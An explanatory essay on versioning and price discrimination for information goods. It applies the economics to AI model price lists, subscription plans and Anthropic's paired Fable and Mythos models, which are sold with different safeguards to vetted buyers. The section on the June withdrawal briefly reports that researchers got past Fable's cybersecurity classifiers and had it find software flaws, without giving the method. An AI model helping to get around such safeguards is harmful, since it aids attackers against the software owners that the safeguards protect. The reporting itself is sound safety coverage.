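# Versioning of information goods and tiered access to AI models

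## How versioning works and when it pays

Versioning means selling several versions of one product at different prices, so that buyers sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. A publisher releases a hardback first and a paperback later, and a software company sells a basic edition and a deluxe one. The practice matters most for information goods, such as software, news or data, which are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian set out the strategy in their book *Information Rules* (1998). AI companies use it when they sell a small, cheap model alongside a large, expensive one.

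### Why sellers price information by value

In a competitive market, price tends towards marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. This is close to ruinous for sellers of information goods, because nearly all their spending goes into the first copy and further copies cost next to nothing. *Pricing Information* (1998), a set of slides from a Berkeley course, gives the example of telephone directories on disc. In 1986 the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a disc of the New York directory. Then ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance entered the market, using Chinese workers paid $3.50 a day. The price of a disc fell to about $200, and competition then pushed it down to marginal cost, which is too low for any seller to recover the cost of compiling the listings.

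A seller whose product is harder to imitate can earn more. The cost of a copy is almost no help in setting the price, so the seller looks at willingness to pay, the most that a buyer would give for the product. Buyers differ in this, so a high price turns away people who would have paid more than a copy costs, while a low price charges the keenest buyers less than they would have paid.

One way out is to charge different people different prices for the same thing. Cinemas do it with student discounts, and the Berkeley slides mention a product whose US edition cost $70 and whose Indian edition cost $5. But the seller has to be able to tell the groups apart. In their notes to the book, Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, imagine a news service with impatient customers, who would pay a lot for immediate information, and patient ones, who would not. If all the impatient customers work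 at investment houses and all the patient ones teach in schools, the seller can charge by employer and the problem is solved. (An AI developer that vets people before giving them a stronger version of a model is checking identity in much the same way.)

Versioning is for sellers who cannot tell how much each buyer would pay. The seller offers everyone the same menu at the same prices, and what each buyer pays depends only on which version they pick. Economists call this self-selection. They call the pricing method second-degree price discrimination, while pricing by group is third-degree.

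### Building down from the top version

In *Versioning Information*, another set of slides from the same course, Varian (1998) advises sellers to design the best version first and then reduce its quality for the low end. The seller then pays for one product and makes the others by removing features. This takes planning, so Varian tells designers to make sure that they can turn features off.

Sellers can version a product on almost any attribute that some buyers care about more than others. Varian lists delay (overnight and slower parcel delivery), speed of operation (the mathematics program Mathematica), capability (Kurzweil's speech software) and features (the accounting program Quicken at $20 and Quicken Deluxe at $60). His list also includes image resolution, the search interface, the format and the completeness of a database.

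Varian thinks one version is too few and ten is probably too many. If the market has natural segments, such as tourists and business travellers for airlines, the seller should match its versions to them. Otherwise, Varian's default is three, because people shy away from extremes. Adding a top version can therefore increase sales of the middle one by making it look moderate. In a study of microwave ovens that the slides mention, 45% of shoppers chose a $179 model over a $109 one. After the seller added a $199 model, 60% chose the $179 one.

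Sometimes the seller goes further and spends money to make the cheap version worse. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) named such products in *Damaged Goods*, and the standard example is IBM's LaserPrinter E. According to Tech Monitor's launch report, it cost $1,500, printed five pages a minute, and could be converted to the ten-page-a-minute model. The report attributed the lower speed to a slower engine from the supplier Okidata. But a lecturer's post, the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), says *PC Magazine* found that the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheap one down. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though the option to convert the printer to double speed seems more consistent with the magazine's.

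Other cases are easier to verify. McAfee (2007) reports in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that Sharp sold two DVD players in the United States that could both play European discs, but hid the necessary button on the cheaper player's remote control under a plastic cover. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover. McAfee also sent a pair of FedEx packages from Pasadena to each of four addresses, one by next-day service and one by second-day. Three of the four second-day packages sat in a Los Angeles depot for a day and then made the trip in one day.

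A company may make its cheaper version worse so that customers who can afford the better one will buy it. The French engineer Dupuit explained this in 1849, in a passage on railways that Varian (2018) quotes at length in *Differential pricing and welfare*. A roof over the third-class carriages would have cost the companies only a few thousand francs. They left poor passengers without one "to frighten the rich", so that those who could afford second class would not travel third.

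### The arithmetic of a two-version menu

An example from the Berkeley slides shows how a seller profits from the fright. Varian supposes that a product has 100 possible buyers and comes in a fast and a slow version, neither of which costs anything to copy. Forty of the buyers, type A, value the fast version at $100 and the slow one at $40. The other sixty, type B, value the fast version at $50 and the slow one at $30.

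If the seller could tell A buyers from B buyers, it would sell everyone the fast version, charging A buyers $100 and B buyers $50, and earn $7,000. Since it cannot, suppose it sells only the fast version, at one price. At $100, only A buyers buy it, and revenue is $4,000. At $50, everyone buys it, and revenue is $5,000, the most the seller can earn with a single price.

If the seller adds the slow version at $30, the most its intended buyers would pay, the seller can charge A buyers no more than $90 for the fast version. The slow version is worth $40 to an A buyer, so buying it at $30 leaves a gain of $10. The fast version is worth $100 to the same buyer, so at a price of $100 it leaves no gain, and all forty A buyers would choose the slow version. At $90 the fast version also leaves a gain of $10. A buyers are then indifferent, and by convention they choose the fast version, though in practice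 the seller would take a few more cents off the price. Forty sales at $90 and sixty at $30 bring in $5,400.

So the cheap version costs the seller something at the top of the range. Shapiro and Varian derive the general rule for two types of buyer. The low type pays its full willingness to pay. The high type pays its own value for the top version, minus whatever it could have gained by buying the low version instead:

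price of fast = A's value for fast − (A's value for slow − B's value for slow)

With the numbers above, that is 100 − (40 − 30) = 90.

The rule also shows why a seller might damage its own product. Each dollar drop in A's value for the slow version lets the seller raise the fast price by a dollar, on forty sales. If B's value drops by a dollar, the seller has to cut both prices by a dollar, on all one hundred sales. Degrading the slow version therefore pays as long as A's value drops more than two and a half times as much as B's. Suppose, in a variation that is not in the slides, that the seller worsens the slow version until A values it at $30 and B at $28. It can now charge $28 for slow and $98 for fast, and it earns $5,600.

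In the general model, the seller lowers the quality of the bottom version until lowering it further would lose as much money from low-end buyers as it would gain from high-end ones. The seller has no reason to degrade the top version, so high-end buyers get the full product. Low-end buyers get less than would be efficient, even when giving them more would cost the seller nothing.

### Who gains and who loses

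Whether versioning is good for anyone besides the seller is a separate question from whether it is profitable. The usual measure is total surplus, which is the value buyers get from what they buy minus the cost of supplying it, regardless of how buyers and sellers divide it. Copies here cost nothing to supply, so total surplus is the value to buyers of everything sold.

In Varian's example, versioning lowers total value from $7,000 to $5,800. At the single price of $50, all 100 buyers get the fast version, which is worth $4,000 in total to the 40 A buyers and $3,000 to the 60 B buyers. Under versioning, the B buyers get the slow version, which is worth $30 to each of them instead of $50. The seller gains $400 and the buyers lose $1,600. Versioning brings in no new buyers, and the B buyers get a worse product only so that the A buyers will pay more for the fast one.

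Another constructed variation reverses the numbers, so that there are sixty A buyers and forty B buyers. The best single price is then $100, which earns $6,000 but leaves the B buyers without the product. If the seller instead offers the slow version at $30 and the fast one at $90, it earns $6,600, and total surplus rises from $6,000 to $7,200.

| Buyers | Offer | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
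|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 A, 60 B | Fast at $50 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| 40 A, 60 B | Fast at $90, slow at $30 | $5,400 | $400 | $5,800 |
| 40 A, 60 B (constructed) | Fast at $98, degraded slow at $28 | $5,600 | $80 | $5,680 |
| 60 A, 40 B (constructed) | Fast at $100 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| 60 A, 40 B (constructed) | Fast at $90, slow at $30 | $6,600 | $600 | $7,200 |

The A buyers gain in the swapped case, although the new version is not meant for them, because the seller has to cut the fast price by $10 to stop them switching. The B buyers only break even at $30. If the fast version is $89 and the new one $29, each A buyer is $11 ahead, each B buyer is $1 ahead, and the seller still makes $6,500, more than the $6,000 it made before. Deneckere and McAfee showed that, for damaged goods in general, deliberately spoiling part of the output can leave the seller and every type of buyer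 better off. This need not happen, as the first two rows of the table show.

The value of versioning depends on whether low-end buyers would have had the product anyway. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Policy*, give the example of a gossip newsletter that a publisher can send out on Wednesday or hold back until Friday. If most readers are patient and a single low price would have reached everyone, the Friday edition only makes the patient readers wait. If most are impatient, a single price would be high, and patient readers would buy only the Friday edition. Versioning then raises revenue from $20,000 to $20,500. If the newsletter costs $20,100 to write, it would not exist without the second version. Because nearly all the cost of an information good is in producing the first copy, this is probably the best argument sellers have for versioning.

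Varian's general test is whether total output rises or falls when a seller starts to charge different prices. If output falls, welfare definitely falls. If output rises, welfare may rise, and some economists would say it probably does. For versioning, the lower price at the high end, which is good for buyers, must also be weighed against the loss of quality at the low end, which is bad and hard to measure. The test also requires knowing what the seller would have done with only one version to sell, which Varian concedes is difficult to prove.

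### When a second version loses money

Versioning does not always raise profit, though it has in every example so far. In another constructed variation, A values the slow version at $60 instead of $40. The seller can still charge B $30 for it, but an A buyer would now gain $30 by choosing it, so the seller can charge at most $70 for the fast version. With forty A buyers and sixty B buyers, selling both versions earns $4,600, less than the $5,000 from selling the fast version alone. With sixty A buyers and forty B buyers, it earns $5,400, less than the $6,000 from the fast version alone.

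The difference lies in relative value. Originally the slow version was worth 40% of the fast one to A and 60% to B. Now it is worth 60% to both. Bhargava and Choudhary (2008), in *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?*, give the rule for a monopolist whose costs do not depend on quality: it can profit from a lower version if it can design one that high-end buyers value less, relative to the full product, than low-end buyers do. They also put the rule in terms of market share. Versioning is optimal when the low version, sold alone at its best price, would reach a larger share of the market than the high version sold alone. With sixty A buyers and the original values, the slow version alone would reach everyone and the fast one alone only 60%, so the second version pays. (With forty A buyers, each version sold alone would reach the whole market, and the comparison of shares is a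 tie. The relative-value form is more use there.)

When both types value the slow version at the same percentage of the fast one, selling both versions earns no more than selling the fast version at the better single price. If that percentage is 60%, revenue from the menu is 60% of what the seller would earn by selling the fast version to everyone at $50, plus 40% of what it would earn by selling it to A alone at $100. For the original mix, that is 60% of $5,000 plus 40% of $4,000, or $4,600. Because menu revenue is a weighted average of the two single-price revenues, it cannot exceed the larger of them.

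McAfee proves the point for a whole range of buyers instead of two types, assuming that each buys at most one unit and that both versions cost the same to supply. Offering the lower version never raises profit if every buyer values it at the same fraction of the full version. It also doesn't raise profit if damaging the product lowers every buyer's valuation by the same dollar amount, because the buyers who value the product most then lose the smallest share of its value by trading down.

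The simple advice to version everything has a large exception. In *Confessions of an Internet Monopolist*, Chappell, Guimaraes and Ozturk (2006) replace the two distinct groups of buyers in Varian's 1997 model of versioning with a smooth spread. They write a buyer's value for a product of quality S as V × S^b, where V is how much the buyer cares about the product overall and b is how steeply value rises with quality. If buyers differ only in V, no second version is profitable for the uniform, normal, exponential and several other familiar distributions. A profitable second version becomes possible if buyers also differ in b. They call Varian's two-group case "a very special one".

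So it is not enough for some buyers to be richer or keener than others. They have to want different things from the product. The Saturday-night rule on cheap air tickets worked well for this reason. Varian imagines fifty business travellers who would pay $500 and fifty tourists who would pay $200. The best single fare is $500, and the tourists stay at home. If the airline sells a $200 ticket to anyone who stays over Saturday night, the tourists hardly mind the condition, while a business traveller who would give more than $300 to be home for the weekend goes on paying $500. Revenue rises from $25,000 to $35,000. The ideal damaged good, as McAfee describes it, keeps as much value as possible for the low-end buyer and as little as possible for the high-end one. In the slide example a slow version worth $50 to both types would do it. The seller could charge $50 and $100 and collect the full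 $7,000, as if it could read every buyer's mind. (That variation is constructed too.)

Costs matter as well. A cheaper version of a physical product usually saves the maker some materials, but a cheaper version of a program saves nothing, so all the profit from offering it has to come from sorting buyers. In an earlier paper, *Information Goods and Vertical Differentiation*, Bhargava and Choudhary (2001) concluded that a range of qualities is not optimal when the highest quality has the best ratio of benefit to cost, and that many information goods fit this description. They assumed that value rises in a straight line with quality, which makes their buyers much like those in McAfee's constant-share case. Their later rule supports versioning in more cases because it lets tastes differ in other ways.

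According to the later paper, a firm with one version should consider adding a lower one when the cost of serving each customer falls, but need not when that cost rises. In the swapped example, with sixty A buyers and forty B buyers, copies cost nothing to supply, and the slow version added $600 to profit by bringing in forty more customers. If every copy, fast or slow, instead costs the seller $20 (another constructed figure), the fast version alone at $100 earns $4,800 after costs, and the two-version menu earns $4,600. The break-even cost is $15 a copy, which is the $600 of extra revenue divided by the forty extra sales.

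## Price lists and subscription plans for AI models

AI companies sell access to their models in two main ways. Software developers pay for each token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. They send requests through an API, an interface to a model that runs on the company's or a cloud provider's computers. Most people who use a chat app pay a flat monthly fee or nothing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell several versions of their models in both ways.

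### Paying by the token

These are prices in late 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Company | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

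The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. Haiku's prices rise fivefold for prompts longer than 100,000 tokens. The prices of the two GPT-6.2 models come from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), and Luna's come from *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

Buyers can also choose how a model runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, fast mode runs Fable at up to 2.5 times the speed and raises its price to $16 and $80. Processing in the United States costs 1.1 times the standard price, and customers who can wait for a batch job pay half. Cached input, text the model has already processed and the company has stored, costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8.

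As an illustration, take a request with 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, and suppose that every model needs the same number of tokens:

| Version | Cost of the request |
|---|---|
| Fable, fast | $2.40 |
| Fable, US-only | $1.32 |
| Fable, standard | $1.20 |
| Opus, fast | $1.20 |
| Fable, batch | $0.60 |
| Opus, standard | $0.60 |
| Fable, all input cached | $0.42 |
| Sonnet, standard | $0.30 |
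| Haiku, standard | $0.015 |

The same answer from Fable costs four times as much in fast mode as in a batch. The models' price ranges also overlap, so a buyer can spend $1.20 on either a faster answer from Opus or one at normal speed from Fable.

OpenAI offers more choices of waiting time. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists six speeds. A million output tokens cost $20 in a batch, $24 within eight hours, $28 within two hours, $40 at the standard speed and $80 in fast mode. The quickest option, Ultrafast, costs $120 through February 2027 and $240 after that.

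Buyers of either company's models can also set the effort, which is how hard the model works on a task. More effort usually means more tokens at the same price per token. Willison, a programmer who tests each new model by having it draw a pelican on a bicycle, paid 11.55 cents for a drawing by GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort and 88.71 cents for one at maximum effort. Sol, which is cheaper per token, cost 13.69 cents at maximum effort, more than Astra at high effort. These are single drawings, but they show that the price per token can be a poor guide to the price of a job.

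### Paying by the month

Anthropic sells four plans to individuals. The allowances below come from Anthropic's plan comparison and the prices from AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*.

| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly allowance | Use of Fable | Monthly API credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | No | None |
| Pro | $20 | 1× | With usage credits | None |
| Max | $100 | 5× | Up to half the allowance | $100 |
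| Ultra | $200 | 10× | Up to half the allowance | $200 |

A unit of weekly allowance costs $20 on every paid plan, so heavy users get no quantity discount. Max and Ultra instead offer access to Fable, priority at busy times, and API credits with a nominal value equal to the full subscription fee.

ChatGPT's prices are similar. Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Go at $8, Plus at $20 and Pro at $100 or $200. In September, Free and Go users had GPT-5.6 Luna, then the smallest model, while Plus users could chat with the larger Sol and adjust how much it reasoned. OpenAI also announced that it would test advertisements on Free and Go in the United States and keep the more expensive plans ad-free. Advertisements make a cheap version worse, as the plastic cover over the button did on Sharp's DVD player, but they also earn the seller money.

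Companies may offer $200 plans partly to make $100 look moderate. Economists call this Goldilocks pricing, and Simonson and Tversky found the effect in the microwave-oven study. Testing for it in AI plans would require the share of subscribers on each plan before and after a company added a more expensive one, and neither company publishes those figures. Subscribers may also buy Max simply because they keep reaching Pro's weekly limit.

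### Which price gaps follow cost

Two versions of an AI model can cost different amounts to supply, unlike two versions of a program. A larger model generally needs more computing for each token. A model also writes its answer one token at a time, which takes more work than reading the prompt.

The discount on cached input probably reflects the company's costs more closely than the other discounts do, because the company has already done most of the processing. Anthropic estimates that caching cuts the delay on long prompts by about 60%, which suggests that its machines do less work. But the price doesn't match the work exactly, since cached input costs $0.20 for both Fable and Opus, although fresh input costs twice as much for Fable as for Opus.

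Features for large organisations are at the other extreme. Anthropic offers audit logs and role-based access on its Enterprise plans but not on its Team plan, though they presumably cost little to extend to one more customer. Small teams can do without these features, but a bank may be unable to buy the product without them. The lower version is therefore worth a much smaller fraction of the full version's value to the bank than to a small team, which is the kind of difference Bhargava and Choudhary's rule requires.

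Price differences between speed tiers partly reflect cost. A company can run batch jobs on machines that would otherwise stand idle, and faster answers usually mean that fewer requests share each chip. But cost alone probably doesn't explain how the price multiples change. An older rate sheet, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, lists fast mode at $30 and $150 for a model with a batch price of $2.50 and $12.50. If batch was half the standard price then, as it is now, fast mode was six times the standard price, compared with twice today. OpenAI's Ultrafast price for Astra is set to double on 1 March 2027, a date the company chose more than three months ahead. The cost of running the model at that speed is unlikely to double that day, so the lower price looks like an introductory offer.

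Price differences between models are the hardest to interpret. Fable costs twice as much as Opus and Opus twice as much as Sonnet, which is suspiciously regular. Every model in the first table charges five times as much for output as for input, whereas in an older copy of OpenAI's *Pricing* the ratio is eight for GPT-5 and six for GPT-5.5. The two companies also have three prices in common. Different models on different computers are unlikely to cost exactly the same to run, so at least one company is probably watching the other's prices.

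The prices may still partly reflect cost. When OpenAI halved the price of Sol in September, it credited better caching and more efficient running of its models, Franzen reports. Competition could also have pushed the price down. Without figures for what each model costs to serve, outsiders cannot tell how much of a price gap is markup.

The surcharge for processing in one region is equally ambiguous. OpenAI charges 10% extra for it on recent models, as Anthropic does for US-only processing. The restriction raises a company's costs because it can't send a request to whichever machine is free. It also picks out customers with legal duties about where their data goes, who may be willing to pay more.

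Anthropic steers customers towards a cheaper version by recommending Opus for most everyday coding and knowledge work, whereas the seller in Varian's example cuts the price of the top version to stop keen buyers choosing a cheaper one. Opus may be good enough for these jobs. In Anthropic's comparison, the two models are nearly level on one rating of knowledge work, with 1800 points for Opus and 1785 for Fable. On another test, the Remote Labor Index, Fable scores 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. How much more a buyer will pay for Fable therefore depends on the buyer's work, which helps Anthropic separate buyers with different needs without deliberately making Opus worse.

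### When serving one customer means turning another away

In the 1998 setting, selling a cheap copy to one reader never takes a copy away from another. A company that runs an AI model, however, has a limited number of chips and may have to delay or refuse some requests in busy periods. The cost of serving one customer then includes what the company would have earned from another customer it turned away.

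Suppose a million output tokens cost $10 to produce and an API customer would pay $40 for them. If some machines are idle, giving those tokens to a subscriber costs the company $10. If every machine is busy, the company spends the $10 either way but loses the $40 sale, so the subscriber's tokens cost it $40. A flat fee makes this worse because the subscriber pays nothing extra for using more, up to the plan's limit.

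The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how a company can deal with the problem. Apidog, a vendor of tools for working with APIs, reported the terms. From 9 to 22 June, Anthropic included Fable in its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. From 23 June, subscribers were to pay for their use of it with metered credits, at the API prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens. At those prices, Anthropic would no longer lose revenue by serving a subscriber ahead of an API customer. (Fable 5 became unavailable for a time after the launch, so the schedule may not have run as planned.)

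A shortage of computing capacity would explain these terms, but so would an ordinary free trial. Subscribers had two weeks to find out what the model was worth to them, and then Anthropic would start charging. A shortage explains the present plans somewhat better, because a free trial does not explain why Max and Ultra subscribers, who pay $100 or more a month, can use only half of their allowance on Fable.

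Priority at busy times would also have been an unusual product in 1998. When computing is scarce, moving a Max subscriber up the queue makes a Pro subscriber wait longer, whereas a publisher can send one reader the news early without delaying anyone else's copy.

### A menu of token budgets

In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, revised March 2026), Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin work out what a seller should offer when computing is costly and users have many tasks. Each user puts a different value on getting each task right. The seller knows how these values vary among users but cannot see any particular user's values. Using more tokens on a task improves the answer, but each additional token helps less than the one before.

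A separate value for every task would normally be too much hidden information to build a menu around. Under an assumption about how tokens turn into accuracy, Bergemann and colleagues show that a single number can replace the whole list. The paper's first version, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), gives a formula for a common special case. Leaving out fine-tuning (extra training on the user's own data), the accuracy of an answer is x^α × y^β, where x is the number of input tokens and y the number of output tokens. If w is the value of a task, the index is:

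θ = (average of w^(1/(1−α−β)) over all tasks)^(1−α−β)

If α + β is one half, a user needs four times as many tokens to double the accuracy of a task, and the index is the square root of the average squared value. A user who values every task at 4 has an index of 4. So does a user who values a quarter of the tasks at 8 and the rest at nothing, since a quarter of 64 is 16. The second user would concentrate the tokens on fewer tasks, but both get the same benefit from any given budget. The seller can therefore treat them as the same customer and again sort buyers by a single number, with the size of the token budget as the quality of the version.

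Suppose half of the users have an index of 4 (the low type) and half have an index of 6 (the high type). Quality q is worth 4q to the low type and 6q to the high type, and it costs q²/2 to supply. One more unit of quality costs about q, so the efficient quality is 4 units for the low type and 6 for the high type.

If the seller offers both versions, it can charge the low type 16 for the low version. But the high type values that version at 24 and would gain 8 by buying it, so the seller can charge only 28 for the high version instead of 36. After costs of 8 and 18, the seller earns 8 from each low type and 10 from each high type, an average of 9.

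The seller does better by making the low version worse. Each unit of quality in that version is worth 4 to the low type, but it also adds 2 to what the high type could gain by switching, and the seller has to give up that 2 on every high-type sale. As the two types are equally common, the unit is effectively worth 4 − 2 = 2 to the seller, which therefore stops at 2 units. The general formula in Bergemann and colleagues' first version is:

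effective value = low value − (number of high types ÷ number of low types) × (high value − low value)

| Menu | Low version | High version | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient quality for both | 4 units at 16 | 6 units at 28 | 9 |
| High version only | None | 6 units at 36 | 9 |
| Best menu | 2 units at 8 | 6 units at 32 | 10 |

Halving the quality of the low version cuts its computing cost by three quarters, from 8 to 2. If high types were twice as common as low types, the effective value would be 4 − 4 = 0, and the seller would drop the low version.

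These two types differ only in how much they value quality overall. McAfee's proof assumes that the cost of a copy does not depend on quality. With that assumption, adding a second version for such buyers would not raise the seller's profit. Here it raises average profit from 9 to 10 because higher quality takes more computing. Giving the low type the full 6 units would cost 18, more than the 16 that the low type would pay for the efficient 4 units.

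### Contracts, several models and open competitors

In the theory, the best menu is a set of committed-spend contracts. Buyers pay for a budget in advance and spend it on different classes of token, each priced at its marginal cost. In the example, the high type pays 32 for computing that costs 18. Because the seller profits from the contract as a whole and not from a markup on input or output tokens, buyers have no reason to distort their mix of the two.

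Bergemann and colleagues see counterparts to the theory in the pricing of Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, including token budgets, plans with minimum or maximum spending, and per-token API prices. Anthropic offers its largest customers better terms for committed spending, but its individual plans match the theory less closely. In the example, the low type pays 4 for each unit of computing cost and the high type pays about 1.8, whereas Claude's weekly allowance costs $20 a unit on every paid plan. Outsiders also cannot check whether the relative prices of tokens within a contract follow their costs.

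The 2026 revision extends the theory to several models on one menu. Claude subscriptions work roughly like this, since one allowance covers several models and the choice of model affects how quickly the allowance runs out. The limit on Fable is harder for the theory to explain. If Fable used up the allowance in proportion to its true cost, including the cost of customers turned away, Anthropic would have little reason to cap Fable at half the allowance.

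Sellers can sort buyers more easily when buyers rank the versions differently. In the first version of the theory, the seller may be able to restrict each package to particular tasks. If one customer cares only about code and another only about contracts, neither has any use for the other's package, and the seller can charge each customer the full amount their own package is worth to them. The seller loses this advantage with a general-purpose budget, which buyers can spend on any task. Offering both fast Opus and standard Fable may recover a little of it, because someone who needs quick replies and someone with a very hard problem can face the same two prices without either wanting the other's choice.

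Bergemann and colleagues also add competition from open-source models, and find that it changes both how much computing each customer gets and which customers the leading company serves. A constructed extension of the two-type example shows how this can happen. Suppose anyone can run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are free to download) at cost, and each unit of quality from it is worth 80% as much as a unit from the leader. The low type could then gain 5.12 by using the open model, and the high type 11.52. The leader has to offer each type at least as large a gain or lose that customer.

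The leader's best menu becomes 3.2 units at 7.68 and 6 units at 24.48, and its average profit falls from 10 to 4.52. The cheap version improves because the leader already has to leave the high type a gain of 11.52, so improving the cheap version up to 3.2 units does not force the high price down any further. If high types were twice as common as low types, the leader would sell nothing to the low types without a competitor, but with the open model available it would offer them the 3.2 units and earn 2.56 on each sale.

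## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, one model in two versions

Anyone who pays can use Claude Fable. Claude Mythos is the same model at the same price, with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic supplies it only to people and organisations whose identity and work it has checked. This sorts buyers by vetting, in which the seller or a government decides which version each buyer may have, regardless of what the buyer would pay.

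### From a restricted model to a pair

Anthropic announced the first model of the line, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, and Anthropic expected attackers to have similar tools soon. It gave access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

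The scheme later grew by about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that the company did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did.

On 9 June, Anthropic judged its safeguards ready and released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale, while the Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. For either version, a million tokens cost $10 as input and $50 as output, which was 40% of the Mythos Preview price.

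Fable's most visible safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered in Fable's place, and the user saw a notice of the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

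Many of the flagged requests were harmless, as Anthropic intended. It set the classifiers to let a request through only if it looked clearly safe, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get past them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable launched with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

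### The June withdrawal

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) attributed the order to the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

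The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify flaws in software. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared hostile actors would do the same. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that if recalling a product over one narrow bypass became the general rule, it would stop nearly every new release in the industry. The company later tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in the report. If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers no abilities they couldn't already get from other models on sale.

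Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos first, on 26 June, to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. For a few days, only the version with fewer safeguards was available, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

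A seller that relies on self-selection does not face the problem Anthropic had in June, because it does not need to identify its customers. A publisher can offer a hardback and a paperback without knowing a reader's name or passport number.

### Who can get Mythos

Anthropic has kept the pairing through two updates. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dates Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to 1 September, and the 5.2 versions followed in the autumn. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its hand-picked list of security partners with a three-tier application process. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

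| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Main evidence | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan | Identity or business check, account of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations on Enterprise or the API | Accreditation, certified testers or proof of past work | 75 | Two weeks |
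| Specialized Access | Testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations on Enterprise or the API | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | 25 | None |

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the tier Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into. All three tiers also cover recent Opus and Sonnet models, whose safeguards can interfere with security work. No tier lifts the biology safeguards.

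Biologists had to wait longer. In late August, Anthropic offered free or discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, but told those in biology and chemistry that they would have to use Opus models. By then it had enrolled the first participants in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program. The program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives researchers Mythos with looser biology safeguards.

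Some customers can use Mythos only indirectly. Since August, Claude Security has used the model to scan customers' code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot prompt the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that companies on Enterprise plans could run these scans at ordinary token prices, and that security firms would build Mythos into their own products in the same way.

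OpenAI vets customers too. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes applying to Anthropic's cyber programme after enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and finds the two similar. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, which have both helpful and harmful applications. OpenAI itself selects the institutions after reviewing their biosafety, security and intended use of the model. An institution must already have a service agreement with OpenAI and request an application through its account representative, whereas a freelance bug hunter with a $20 Claude plan and a passport can apply for Defense Access.

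### What Fable's users give up

Fable scores almost as high as Mythos on most published tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. That 0.7-point gap is well within the noise, since Anthropic put the standard error on the same test at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for the 5.1 generation. *Made with Fable 5.1*, also from Anthropic, reports a wider gap on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Because the two versions are the same model, any real gap comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards were triggered.

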